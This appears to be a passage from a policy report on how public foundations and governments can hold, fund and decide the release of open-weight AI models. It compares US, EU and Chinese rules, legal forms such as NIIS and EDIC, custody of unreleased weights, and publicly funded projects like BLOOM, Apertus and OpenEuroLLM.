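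Supporters of the exemption have a reasonable case on competition. If review slowed the release of American open models or made it more expensive, users would have more reason to choose Chinese ones, which Hedlin expects to spread anyway. The current risk may also be modest, since the best American open models are well behind the best closed ones. And once the weights are public, government testers can examine them without the developer's help.

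Testing after a model's weights are published comes too late, because nobody can recall the copies if the result is bad. Review before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones. The exemption also depends on the model's licence and the developer's nationality, neither of which indicates how dangerous the model is.

The competitive argument supports exempting models that add little to what people can already download. It is much weaker for an American open model that surpasses the Chinese ones, because users could not get the same abilities elsewhere. A review that exempted models with low marginal risk would exclude most releases but still cover the few that add substantial risk. A foundation can apply this rule itself by asking CAISI or another public evaluator to test any model that might outperform all other open models.

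State law may impose duties that federal law does not. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a report on a new model by the time they make it available, and tell the state about certain serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, but few foundations would earn that much. The federal government has set out to challenge state AI laws, so a foundation should check the current law before each release.

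### American export controls on weights

The United States could instead restrict weights through export law. Cremean (2026), in the law-review article *AI Export Controls*, argues that the Export Control Reform Act, the main law on exports with both civilian and military uses, authorises controls on commercial AI, but treats open source as a complication. Export controls normally distinguish between recipients, allowing a sale to Canada, for example, but not to Iran. Anyone can download public weights, so a control that kept them from Iran would also have to stop the developer from publishing them for Canadians.

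American export rules largely avoid this problem because they don't cover technology and software published without limits on further distribution. The first control on model weights, which the Biden administration introduced in January 2025, applied only to certain advanced closed models, according to *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a translation of the rule by the Chinese think tank 赛迪智库. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, the same number China now proposes. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

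Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) reported that groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy, wanted the 2025 export control rule to go further and take account of open-source models. A senior official told reporters at the time that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that lead depends on keeping weights secret, publishing them would let Chinese developers close the gap.

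This argument is now weaker for the open models that American companies release. The leading ones are behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so banning their publication would keep little from China and would deprive American and allied users of an American option. The argument would be strong again if an American foundation wanted to publish the weights of a model nearly as capable as the best closed ones. Even then, a ban might face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Whether the amendment protects weights is less clear, because nobody can read them as an explanation of an idea, as programmers can with code.

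The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, advised in 2024 against restricting open weights for the time being, but Congress can change the law. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. If applied strictly, the bill could stop an American foundation from building on DeepSeek or Kimi, and perhaps from publishing weights that people in China could download. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, but its supporters could reintroduce it.

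Export rules can matter more during a staged release than after the weights are public. If a foundation sends weights privately to testers in three countries, it has not published them, so it cannot rely on the exclusion for published technology. The rescinded rule no longer restricts these transfers, but sanctions and limits on dealings with certain military users may. The foundation should screen and keep a list of everyone who receives the weights before publication.

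### The EU's partial exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It places duties on a model's provider, which is whoever develops the model or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name. A foundation would normally be the provider if it commissions a model and publishes it under its own brand, even if it charges nothing, but usually not if it only hosts a copy of someone else's model.

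Providers normally have four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts open-source models from the first two. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the architecture and how to use the model. Qualifying providers based outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there.

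This exemption makes sense because publishing a model already gives users much of the information the first two duties are meant to supply. Publication does not show what was in the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the other two duties remain. These can be difficult to meet for a foundation that takes over a finished model, because the original developer may not have recorded or disclosed its data. The foundation should obtain the training summary before it accepts the model.

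A foundation that chooses a restrictive licence can lose the exemption. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it excludes users above a certain size. A foundation might want such limits for safety or to raise money, but it would then have to produce the full documentation.

A model loses the exemption entirely if it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm arising from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure in China's draft. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or reach. The model with 2 trillion parameters described above would fall just below the EU's computing threshold, even though China would restrict it. A model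 with 200 billion parameters that used all of them for each of 15 trillion pieces of text would need 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, which is over the EU's threshold, but it would be well under both of China's size thresholds.

A provider of such a model must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they will often know before training ends. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks. Unless the Commission agrees, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents.

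The exemption stops here mainly because releasing a model's weights helps outsiders understand it but does not reduce what it can do. According to the Act's preamble, the Commission particularly needs early notice of planned open-source releases because compliance may be harder once the model is out. That reasoning fits what is known about downloaded weights. Some of the duties suit open-weight models less well. Theft is a serious concern while a model is secret but hardly matters once anyone can download it, and a foundation can find out about incidents involving private copies only if somebody reports them.

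The Commission does not have to approve each release, but since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, such an order is useful only before publication or against copies that the provider still hosts. A foundation near the threshold should contact the Commission's AI Office while it can still change its plans.

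Many foundations will adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Under the Commission's guidelines, a foundation that does this also counts as a provider if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less. A foundation that fine-tunes a Chinese open model for a minority language, for instance, would probably not take on the original developer's duties, though it should keep a record of the computing it used.

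### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act reaches weights

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, an open-source software steward is a legal body, other than the manufacturer, that provides sustained support for particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. Software foundations are the obvious example. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers, and the Act exempts them from administrative fines.

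A steward must have a documented security policy that encourages developers to build secure products and handle vulnerabilities properly. It must cooperate with the national market-surveillance authority, which in Germany is the BSI. To the extent that it takes part in development, it must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. It must also report severe security incidents that affect the systems it provides for developers. Manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026. The steward's duties apply from 11 December 2027, so a foundation starting now has a year to prepare.

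The Act does not mention model weights, and there are arguments both for and against its covering them. It covers software, which it defines in terms of computer code, and open-source software, whose source code people share openly. Read literally, these definitions exclude weights, because weights have no source code in the usual sense and a file containing only weights cannot do anything until a program loads it.

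However, foundations rarely publish weights alone. They usually add code that runs the model, converts text into numbers and sometimes connects the model to other tools, and customers receive all this as one working product. Some file formats for weights can also carry hidden code that runs when a user opens the file, which is the kind of flaw the Act is meant to address. Some AI systems clearly can count as digital products under the Act, because it has special rules for those that the AI Act classifies as high-risk.

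The code that comes with a model is therefore very likely to fall under the Act if businesses are meant to use it, but whether the weights do is uncertain until the Commission or a court decides. A foundation can avoid much of the uncertainty by applying one security policy to the whole package. This would add little work, since it needs a way to receive and publish reports of flaws anyway. It should be more careful about charging for the model, because an organisation that sells a product may count as its manufacturer and lose the lighter rules.

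Even if the Act does cover weights, it would not determine whether a foundation should release them. It deals with flaws that let attackers harm a product's users, such as malicious code in a download. A model that helps its user attack someone else may be working as its developers intended. The decision whether to release a model with dangerous abilities therefore falls under the AI Act if the model is powerful enough, and otherwise largely under the foundation's own rules.

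### Whom to tell and who can refuse

The table sets out the position in early December 2026. The second row describes the Chinese proposal, which the ministries may still change.

| Situation | Whom to tell before release | Who can refuse | What the foundation still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on China's draft list, until the new catalogue takes effect | The exporter registers with the commerce ministry | The announcement requires registration, not a licence, but existing export bans still apply | Whether to accept the model and when to publish it |
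| Restricted model under China's draft | The exporter applies for a licence, automatic for open-sourcing | The Chinese authorities, which would also block any prohibited technology | The timing and licence terms, once the exporter has permission |
| Chinese weights that are already public | Nobody, under the draft | Nobody, under the draft | Whether to host, adapt or republish them, within the original licence |
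| American open-weight model | Nobody under the reported federal framework, though California requires a public report on the largest models | No federal reviewer, though sanctions may bar certain recipients | Almost everything, including whether to ask CAISI for a test |
| Open-source model in the EU without systemic risk | The public, through a summary of the training content | Nobody in advance, though the Commission can enforce the remaining duties | Whether and how to release, with a licence that keeps the exemption |
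| Open-source model in the EU with systemic risk | The Commission, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | No approval needed, but the Commission can order restrictions or withdrawal | Whether to release after assessing and reducing the risks |
| Software published with a model in the EU, from December 2027 | Nobody in advance, though a steward must report certain flaws and incidents | A market-surveillance authority can act against an unsafe product | The design and timing of releases, under a documented security policy |

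## Choosing the legal form

A foundation that holds a model can be set up as a legal foundation, an association, a company or a special body under EU law. The choice determines who can join, who appoints the people in charge, who owns the weights and what happens when a member leaves.

Governments have taken part in open software through at least seven forms:

| Form and example | Members | Who appoints the leadership | Who owns the assets | How a member leaves |
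|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association of states: Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS), which develops the data-exchange software X-Road | Estonia, Finland and Iceland, each through a ministry | The general meeting of members | The association; if it dissolves, the members split the remainder equally | Six months' notice, with no refund of fees |
| Association of municipalities: OS2, Denmark | Municipalities and other public bodies | The members, who elect a board | The association, though an open licence lets anyone use the code | As the association's statutes provide |
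| State-owned company: Centre for Digital Sovereignty (ZenDiS), Germany | The federal government, as shareholder | The shareholder | The company | By transferring its shares |
| European consortium: Digital Commons EDIC | EU states, and other bodies if the statutes allow | The assembly of members | The consortium; if it closes, the members share the remainder according to what they paid, or a successor receives it | As the consortium's statutes provide |
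| University-hosted project: MOSIP, India, which makes software for national identity systems | None | The university and its partners | Normally the university | A government stops using the software, or a funder ends its grant |
| Industry foundation with public members: Open Mobility Foundation, United States | Cities and companies | The public members | The foundation | Usually by ending a paid membership |
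| Foundation under ministry supervision: OpenAtom, China | None, though companies support it as donors | The outgoing council, the main donors and the ministry, under China's standard charter for foundations | The foundation; if it closes, the remainder must go to public-benefit purposes | A donor stops giving but cannot take back its donations |

All seven publish their code, so their rules barely cover an asset that must stay secret until someone decides to release it. A public body that copies one of these forms will have to add its own rules for such an asset.

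### Forms that governments control

NIIS grew out of a working partnership between Estonia and Finland. Estonia began using X-Road nationwide in 2001, and by 2013 Finland was working with it on the software. *Best Practices for the Governance of Digital Public Goods* (Eaves, Bolte and colleagues, 2022), a study from Harvard's Ash Center, describes how the two countries kept a single source code and handled their differences through settings. Their agencies worked under a cooperation agreement until the countries founded NIIS in 2017, and Iceland joined in 2021.

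NIIS's *Articles of Association of the MTÜ Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions* let the members appoint and dismiss a management board of up to three people. They have appointed one person, who serves as chief executive. NIIS's *General Meeting* also describes an advisory group of officials that cannot make decisions. NIIS says five other governments, including Ukraine and Québec, take part as associate members.

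This form would let a few governments put one accountable person in charge of a model. But the articles give every member the right to "all kinds of information" about the association's activities. That right is harmless when the code is public, but with an unreleased model, a ministry could argue that it covers the weights or the details of a dangerous test result. The equal split of assets on dissolution is also awkward, because states cannot divide a model like money. Each would probably ask for a full copy, which it could then publish without the others' agreement. A new association should deal with weights separately in its articles.

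OS2 uses a similar form for much smaller public bodies. Denmark has no general law on associations, so the founders can write most of the rules themselves. The form could work well for a modest model, such as an existing open one that municipalities fine-tune for Danish casework. Because members can choose their projects, the statutes would need to say whether all members decide on a model's release or only the municipalities that paid for it. Municipalities rarely have staff who can test for dangerous abilities, so OS2's form is a poor fit for a very capable model.

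A company gives its owner the most direct control. The German federal government founded ZenDiS in 2022 as a limited company and planned to let the federal states become shareholders too. Under German law, the shareholders of such a company can give its managing directors binding instructions. A ministry could therefore order the company to publish or withhold a model, and it would be clear who was responsible.

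A company is less suitable for sharing control between countries. A foreign state could buy a share, but the majority owner could outvote it. To leave, the foreign state would need someone to take over its share, unless the company's articles offered another way out. Under EU procurement law, public bodies that control a company can give it work without a tender if more than 80% of its activity is for them and, with few exceptions, no private investor owns a share. The company would usually lose this advantage if an AI developer received a stake in return for its weights.

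A European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC) is a legal form that the European Union created in 2022 for projects that several member states run together. At least three member states must belong and contribute money or other resources. Companies, universities, international organisations and some non-EU countries may also join if the statutes allow it, but the member states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much the others contribute. Every member state recognises the consortium as a legal person, so it can own property and sign contracts across the EU.

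France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands applied to set up the Digital Commons EDIC on 8 July 2025, and *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025) established it less than four months later. Its director started work in April 2026. By then NGI Commons listed five founders, with Luxembourg as the fifth, and seven observers, who have no vote.

The Alliance for Language Technologies (ALT-EDIC), another consortium of this type, has existed since February 2024. According to CNR-ILC's *Digital Infrastructures*, it focuses on large language models and European language data. The European Commission says the consortium will create a repository of existing open-source models for companies to reuse. The EU has therefore accepted work on large language models as a purpose for this legal form, but a repository of models that are already public doesn't require the hardest decisions about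 release.

Two general rules for EDICs could cause trouble with unreleased weights. A consortium must publish its assembly's decisions within 15 days. If the assembly withheld a model because it could help someone make a weapon, thieves might learn from the published decision that the file was worth stealing, so the decision would need careful wording. The Commission attends the assembly without a vote, but it can veto decisions that relate only to activities funded by a centrally managed EU programme. It might therefore be able to block the release of a model trained with such money.

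### Forms that governments join or supervise

MOSIP is based at the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore, although Eaves and colleagues say it is at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. They describe an executive committee of university staff, funders and technologists that advises on strategy, and another committee for technical decisions. An international group that includes government advisers also gives guidance. Countries that use the software are not members, so they have no vote.

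A university can start such a project quickly because it already has a legal identity, staff and perhaps a supercomputer. But it would be legally responsible for releasing the model, and many researchers and students might have access to its systems. A government that wants a say would have to get it by contract.

Companies can also take control of university projects. Kuali began as a group of universities and colleges that wanted to build financial software together. Eaves and colleagues report that by 2022 a commercial company decided how Kuali's products developed and treated the universities as customers who could offer input. Universities in an AI model project should make sure nobody can transfer the weights to a company without their consent.

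The Open Mobility Foundation develops software standards that help cities manage shared scooters and other vehicles. Under its by-laws, cities control scope and strategy, while companies share the technical work. This structure would suit an AI model foundation that needs companies' engineers and computing power but wants public bodies to decide on releases.

In other industry foundations, the members that pay the most have more power. *A Survey of Software Foundations in Open Source* (Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, 2020) found that members at each of the top two fee levels of the Cloud Foundry Foundation elected their own directors. At the Fintech Open Source Foundation, only members at the highest of four levels took part in members' meetings. A ministry that paid the lowest fee in such a foundation would have little influence over a release, and companies that stood to profit from the release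 could outvote the ministry. Companies could also stop paying after the release, leaving the public members to deal with the consequences.

OpenAtom began in 2020 with the support of large Chinese technology companies. It hosts OpenHarmony, an operating system based on code from Huawei. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises the foundation. Under China's rules for foundations, OpenAtom needs the ministry's approval to change its charter, and the ministry reviews its annual report before OpenAtom files it. Serving officials cannot be chair, vice-chair or secretary general. The ministry can therefore influence the foundation considerably without running it day to day.

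Under this arrangement, the ministry could raise concerns about a model early, but the council would formally make the decision. The export rules, which a different ministry enforces, would still apply. Foreign governments could donate or contribute to a project, but they would have no role comparable to that of the Chinese ministry. This form is therefore better suited to a country that wants to guide its own companies than to a group of countries that want to share control.

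### What the legal form leaves undecided

The legal form determines who runs an organisation, but often not who makes decisions about its software. Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot examined this in the published documents of 101 software foundations. They started from a list kept by an online community of foundation representatives and added foundations from other sources and their own knowledge. One classified the foundations, and the other independently rechecked a random 30% for each question. They agreed more than 80% of the time and discussed their disagreements.

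For 45 of the 101 foundations, the published documents lacked at least one of four basics: the mission, organisation, projects or by-laws. The by-laws were the hardest to find. Fifty-seven of the 101 supported the development of particular software. The researchers then studied in depth the 27 of these that were also international, independent of other foundations and open about the four basics.

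Even among these 27, the rules for running projects were perhaps the most neglected subject. They were often scattered across several documents, and it was unclear who accepted or refused a change. About half of the 27 had a technical board, which usually only gave advice. The Apache Software Foundation, a clear exception, required at least three binding votes in favour of a release and was the only one whose by-laws made approving releases part of the business of its meetings.

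The 27 organisations were fairly democratic. Members usually elected the board, often for one-year terms, and most decisions needed a majority. But six organisations admitted only paying members, and three had no members, so a government could not get a vote in those three by joining.

The survey is from 2020, so foundations may have changed their rules since then. Published rules also do not show who has influence in practice. The survey offers little evidence about public members, since fewer than ten of the 101 foundations worked on involving governments in open source. Still, if well-documented foundations often do not say how their projects make decisions, the founders of a model foundation should not expect standard by-laws to include a release procedure.

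Eaves and colleagues give more specific advice for digital public goods, which are open software, data, AI models and similar resources that governments and others share. They reviewed case studies and earlier research, and interviewed more than 20 people from open-source communities, governments, international organisations and non-profits. They recommend a written purpose, a code of conduct, suitable governing bodies, a deliberate choice of who is represented, and rules for outside contributors.

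They recommend one board for strategy and another for technology once a project has grown into a shared product. The strategy board sets the overall direction, fees and membership criteria, and the technology board decides about code and parts of the project. By this reasoning, the strategy board should decide on releases, using evidence from the technology board.

They also found few projects that had made a good transition from a small, informal group to a larger one. A model foundation should therefore decide how new members join before it has a model that others want to control.

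The study probably overrepresents successes, because failed projects are hard to find and their former participants are often reluctant to talk. The researchers found their interviewees partly through their own contacts, and there were too few shared public projects with formal governance to draw statistical conclusions. Their advice is a sensible starting point, but they did not test whether projects that follow it do better.

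### What weights add to software practice

Most legal forms limit members' losses if the organisation cannot pay its debts. Members of the Digital Commons EDIC, for example, are liable only up to their financial contributions, and the consortium must insure itself against the risks of its activities. These protections are usually enough for software, but they may not be for open-weight models, because a release cannot be reversed and claims over a harmful model could continue for years.

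Limited liability protects members from the foundation's debts, but not necessarily from claims about their own conduct. A court might still hold a ministry responsible if its officials had hidden a dangerous test result from the other members. If the foundation dissolves and distributes its assets, people it has harmed may have nobody left to compensate them. Founders can reduce this risk by setting money aside or by buying insurance that continues for several years after the foundation closes.

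The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A foundation that gives its weights away under an open licence may benefit from this exemption, but should take legal advice before it charges for access. A company that builds the model into a paid product may still be liable for that product.

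Training a successor costs far more than releasing the next version of most software. The 200-billion-parameter model described earlier needs 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. A chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would take 4.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, or 12.5 million hours. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the final training run would cost $25 million. Staff, data and failed attempts would add to this.

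An association that collects annual fees may struggle to pay for a training run. NIIS's members set the fee for each financial year and can leave with six months' notice. That works for steady maintenance, but a member could leave a model foundation after the foundation had reserved computing power and before it had finished paying for it. Members should commit to the whole cost before training starts, even if they can leave the organisation before that cost is paid.

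To train a successor model, the foundation needs training data, code and engineers as well as the weights. If one university owns the data and another employs the engineers, the remaining members may be unable to replace the model after either university leaves. The founding agreement should specify who owns the data and the training code, and let the foundation keep using both after a member leaves.

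Before release, the weights also need protection from theft. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Software foundations have little experience with this problem because they normally work in public. If five members each keep a copy, a thief needs to break into only the least secure of the five systems, and any member could publish the model without the others' consent.

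Encryption can help with joint custody. The members encrypt the weights and split the key into pieces, so that a set number of pieces is needed to rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing. If five members hold one piece each and any four pieces can rebuild the key, no three members can unlock the stored file by themselves. This protects the weights only while they are encrypted. Testing the model requires loading the decrypted weights onto a computer, and its administrators could copy them. The members should therefore test the model at one well-protected site and not send copies to each testing team.

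### Three countries and two universities

If three EU countries and two universities have trained a model together and want to hold it jointly until they decide whether to publish it, they could form an association like NIIS or apply to set up an EDIC.

The association is easier to adapt. The universities might not qualify under NIIS's own articles, because members must have the power to put core digital government systems into use, but a new association can write a broader rule. The association's main weakness is that copying NIIS's voting rule unchanged would give a university the same vote as a country. If each member has one vote and a simple majority decides, the two universities and one country could publish the weights against the wishes of the other two countries.

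NIIS's rules on leaving would not protect the weights either. A country that left would get no refund, but the articles would not require it to delete its copy. After its six months' notice, the association's decisions would no longer bind it, so it could publish the model without the association's approval.

The states must hold a majority of the votes in an EDIC, but that alone does not solve the voting problem. If the three countries and two universities each have one vote, the countries hold a majority, yet the universities and one country could still outvote the other two countries. The statutes would also have to require a majority of the states for a release.

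The universities could instead take part on behalf of their countries, since EU law lets a public body represent a member state in an EDIC. Italy contributes to ALT-EDIC through research institutes, including CNR-ILC. But a university in that position would exercise its government's rights, so it would lose its independent voice.

The more serious problem with an EDIC is that it must have at least three member states, and this one would have exactly three. If one left, the consortium would no longer meet that requirement, just when the others needed a secure owner for the weights. A country outside the EU could not take its place. The remaining members could not quickly change the statutes either, because the Commission has 60 days to object to most changes, and changes to some essential elements need a new Commission decision. An association on the NIIS model would continue with the four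 remaining members and dissolve only if fewer than two were left.

With only three countries, the association is therefore the better choice, provided that its articles require most of the states to approve a release. If two more EU countries joined, an EDIC would become more attractive, because one departure would no longer threaten it and the members would have a legal body that every EU country recognises.

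Under either form, the five should sign a custody agreement before anyone receives the weights. It should name the one or two sites that may hold copies and the organisation that receives the weights if the joint body closes. A member that leaves should give up its piece of the key and its access, delete any copies and keep what it knows confidential. The remaining members would then create a new key. But nobody can prove that a former member has kept no copy, so the safest arrangement is never to give individual members a copy.

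## Paying for models with public money

A public funder can set grant conditions, pay in stages, control a model's computing time, or threaten to withhold the next grant. Any of these can make a release safer, but they can also push a foundation to publish a model before anyone has tested it properly.

### How funding influences a release

In February 2024 the EU opened a call for an open-source language model that businesses could fine-tune. EuroAccess, a guide to EU grants, lists a budget of €25 million and a normal funding rate of 50%. ERRIN's *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning* reproduces the call text, which commits the project to releasing the model "under an open licence", so the EU had largely decided on an open release before anyone applied.

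Swiss grants give researchers more freedom to decide whether to release their models. The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, gives researchers time on Alps, a public supercomputer. Its 2025 *Call for Large Grants* required applicants to describe how they would distribute and license their results. Open weights counted in a proposal's favour, but only as part of one of several criteria. The initiative also warned winners that it might ask them to clarify "how or if" they would open-source the results, so withholding a model remained possible. The 2026 call may put more pressure on applicants to release their work, since the initiative lists open models, software and data as expected outcomes.

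A funder that supplies computing time can also set the pace of a project. The 2025 Swiss grants lasted a year, and the initiative expected projects to use two-thirds of their hours in the first six months. A project with 900,000 hours would have 300,000 left for the second half of the year, when its developers would probably be testing the model. If the tests showed that the training data should have excluded some dangerous material, the developers might not have enough hours left to retrain the model. A funder can prevent this by reserving some hours for testing and repairs.

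Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, pays in stages. It chose ten teams to compete for €125 million to build new AI labs, with up to €26.5 million for each team (SPRIND, 2026). At most three teams will reach the last stage, which offers up to €15.5 million per team, more than half of the maximum a team can receive.

The funder of a model foundation could use the same method, but it should choose the condition for the last payment carefully. Suppose it holds back €6 million of a €20 million grant. If the funder pays this money when the weights are public, a foundation that finds a danger in its final tests loses €6 million by withholding them. If the funder instead pays once the foundation has completed the tests and published its decision with reasons, the foundation receives the same amount whatever it decides.

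A foundation may rush to release a model if it fears its grant will not be renewed. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-backed project, received more than 10 million hours on four European supercomputers in December 2025 (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). Three months later, its coordinator said in *First year progress and next steps* (2026) that getting enough computing time for the final models was still a significant challenge. A project in this position has a reason to publish something that shows progress, though nothing suggests that OpenEuroLLM rushed a release for this reason. Funders can reduce the temptation by stating in advance that a well-justified decision to withhold a model will not count against the next application.

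### Five publicly funded projects

The table compares five projects in which governments or public institutions provided money or computing time.

| Project | Who paid, and how much | Who decided on release | Licence | What the project published | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Foundation, UAE | Abu Dhabi's government, through a research institute: $300 million pledged | Apparently the institute, not the foundation | Apache 2.0 for some models, the institute's own licences for others | The institute published the Falcon weights | The institute continued to develop Falcon; there is little sign of separate work by the foundation |
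| BLOOM, France | The French state: computing time worth about €3 million; Hugging Face also paid staff | Hugging Face had the final say | A licence that forbids certain uses | Weights, code and part of the data | The project ended, but the weights are still available |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Public institutions: over 10 million computing hours and 20 million francs, shared with other research | The institutions that built it | Apache 2.0 | Weights, intermediate versions, training code and data documentation | Version 1.5 appeared in July 2026, and the team plans more |
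| OpenEuroLLM, EU | €37.4 million in total, including €20.65 million from the EU, plus computing time | The consortium, very probably under a grant condition requiring an open licence | Apache 2.0 | Weights, intermediate versions, code, logs and most of the data | A version that follows instructions is due soon, and the team plans a larger model |
| Current AI, backed by France | €100 million from France; over $400 million committed in total | It has used a model that others released | Not applicable to weights so far | An experimental open-source chatbot | It had just begun spending in July 2026 and wants to raise $2.5 billion |

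The Falcon Foundation received the largest single pledge. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which develops the Falcon models, launched it as a non-profit in February 2024 and spoke of "cooperative decision-making among the contributors" (Technology Innovation Institute, 2024). But as Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* explained, Abu Dhabi's government owned TII and had provided the foundation's money, so the funder, the developer and the founding member all belonged to one government.

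There is no good evidence that the foundation ever acted independently. Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond*, a later profile of Abu Dhabi's AI policy, describes the foundation in much the same words as the launch announcement and names no board, grants or decisions. Amazon (2025) named TII as the organisation offering Falcon models when it announced wider access to them. The foundation may have done work that attracted no attention, but a government thinking of joining it should first ask for its by-laws, accounts and the minutes of a release decision.

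Falcon's licences also suggest that TII makes the decisions. In 2023 TII asked some commercial users of Falcon 40B for royalties, then waived them and switched to Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use. A few months later it released the larger Falcon 180B on stricter terms that required companies to get permission to offer it as a hosted service. After the foundation's launch, TII released Falcon 2 and Falcon 3 under its own licence, which is based on Apache 2.0 but adds an acceptable use policy. A foundation with real authority over the models would probably have set these terms itself.

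France helped pay for BLOOM by supplying computing time, but did not control the model. More than 1,000 volunteers from 66 countries developed the 176-billion-parameter model through the BigScience Workshop, a research project. They trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and published it in July 2022. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues report in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) that Hugging Face coordinated the project and was the only participant that dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say on decisions, and the project's members wrote the licence.

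In Switzerland the funders and developers were much more closely linked. EPFL's *Apertus* says the model was funded by the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and the board that oversees the federal universities. EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS released it in September 2025. The Swiss AI Initiative's *4th Large Project Call* puts the initiative's initial funding at over 10 million chip-hours and 20 million francs. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the hours alone would be worth about $20 million, although some of them went to other research.

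The Apertus team filtered out personal data and respected websites' requests not to use their content, even if the team had already collected it. EPFL's announcement describes these checks in some detail but does not mention tests for dangerous abilities. This omission matters less for Apertus than it would for a leading model. One of the project's leaders told CSCS (2026) that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

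The EU provided just over half of OpenEuroLLM's budget. ELLIS's *OpenEuroLLM* gives the total as €37.4 million, and STEP, an EU scheme that promotes strategic technologies, gives the EU's share as €20.65 million. The consortium's 20 partners include universities, companies and supercomputer centres. The grant very probably came from the 2024 call described above, because both belong to the same EU programme and the EU's share fits the call's funding rate.

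By July 2026 OpenEuroLLM had released the weights of early versions of Prelude 9B, its first official model, before it had finished training. One version had been trained on about 1 trillion of the planned 10 trillion pieces of text. OpenEuroLLM said in the accompanying notes that evaluation was still under way and that it had done no safety training. The consortium announced the finished model on 2 December but had yet to publish the data from the last phase of training, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* warns that the model has no refusal behaviour and needs further safety work before anyone uses it as a chatbot.

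Publishing first and testing later was reasonable for Prelude. Training it took about 6 × (9 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 5.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, by the rule of thumb introduced earlier. That is about a twentieth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Far more capable models were already public, and researchers can use the early versions to study how a model learns. The same practice would be reckless with a model that might outperform every other open one, because even an early version could be dangerous.

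Current AI mainly funds other people's work. It began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with support from France, Google, Salesforce and several philanthropies (Kahn 2025, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*). *New partnership to promote public interest AI*, by the MacArthur Foundation, one of the funders, gives an initial investment of $400 million and a five-year target of $2.5 billion. In July 2026, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc 2026) put commitments at just over $400 million, so the total had barely grown in 17 months.

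So far Current AI has chosen among published models. It selected Apertus for Alpha Chat, a chatbot that it and its partners built in seven weeks. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* lists the criteria as openness, governance, ability in many languages and the origin of the model's components. An organisation with $400 million could influence releases by announcing its criteria, since developers who want to be chosen will try to meet them. If Current AI added independent safety tests, it would reward careful releases as well as open ones.

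### Who holds authority in open model projects

The BLOOM findings come from a broader study of how people collaborate on open language models. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. They started from the 250 most-downloaded models in a group that others had often adapted, and added projects known for working openly, such as BigScience. Two researchers coded each interview, and the interviewees checked the results. The study distinguishes five kinds of governance:

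| Kind of project | Example | Who holds authority |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama | The company, which can also restrict later use through its licence |
| One research institute | AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, though partners and donors have informal influence |
| Several institutes | OpenGPT-X, Germany | The partners, as their agreement provides |
| Volunteers supported by a non-profit | EleutherAI's Pythia | A core group employed by the non-profit or close to it |
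| Volunteers supported by a company | BigScience's BLOOM | The company has great influence and sometimes the final say |

In most of these projects a small group makes the main decisions, even when thousands of people contribute. The Polish project SpeakLeash has about 100 active members in its online community who help collect data and judge its quality, but the founders decide how to train its models.

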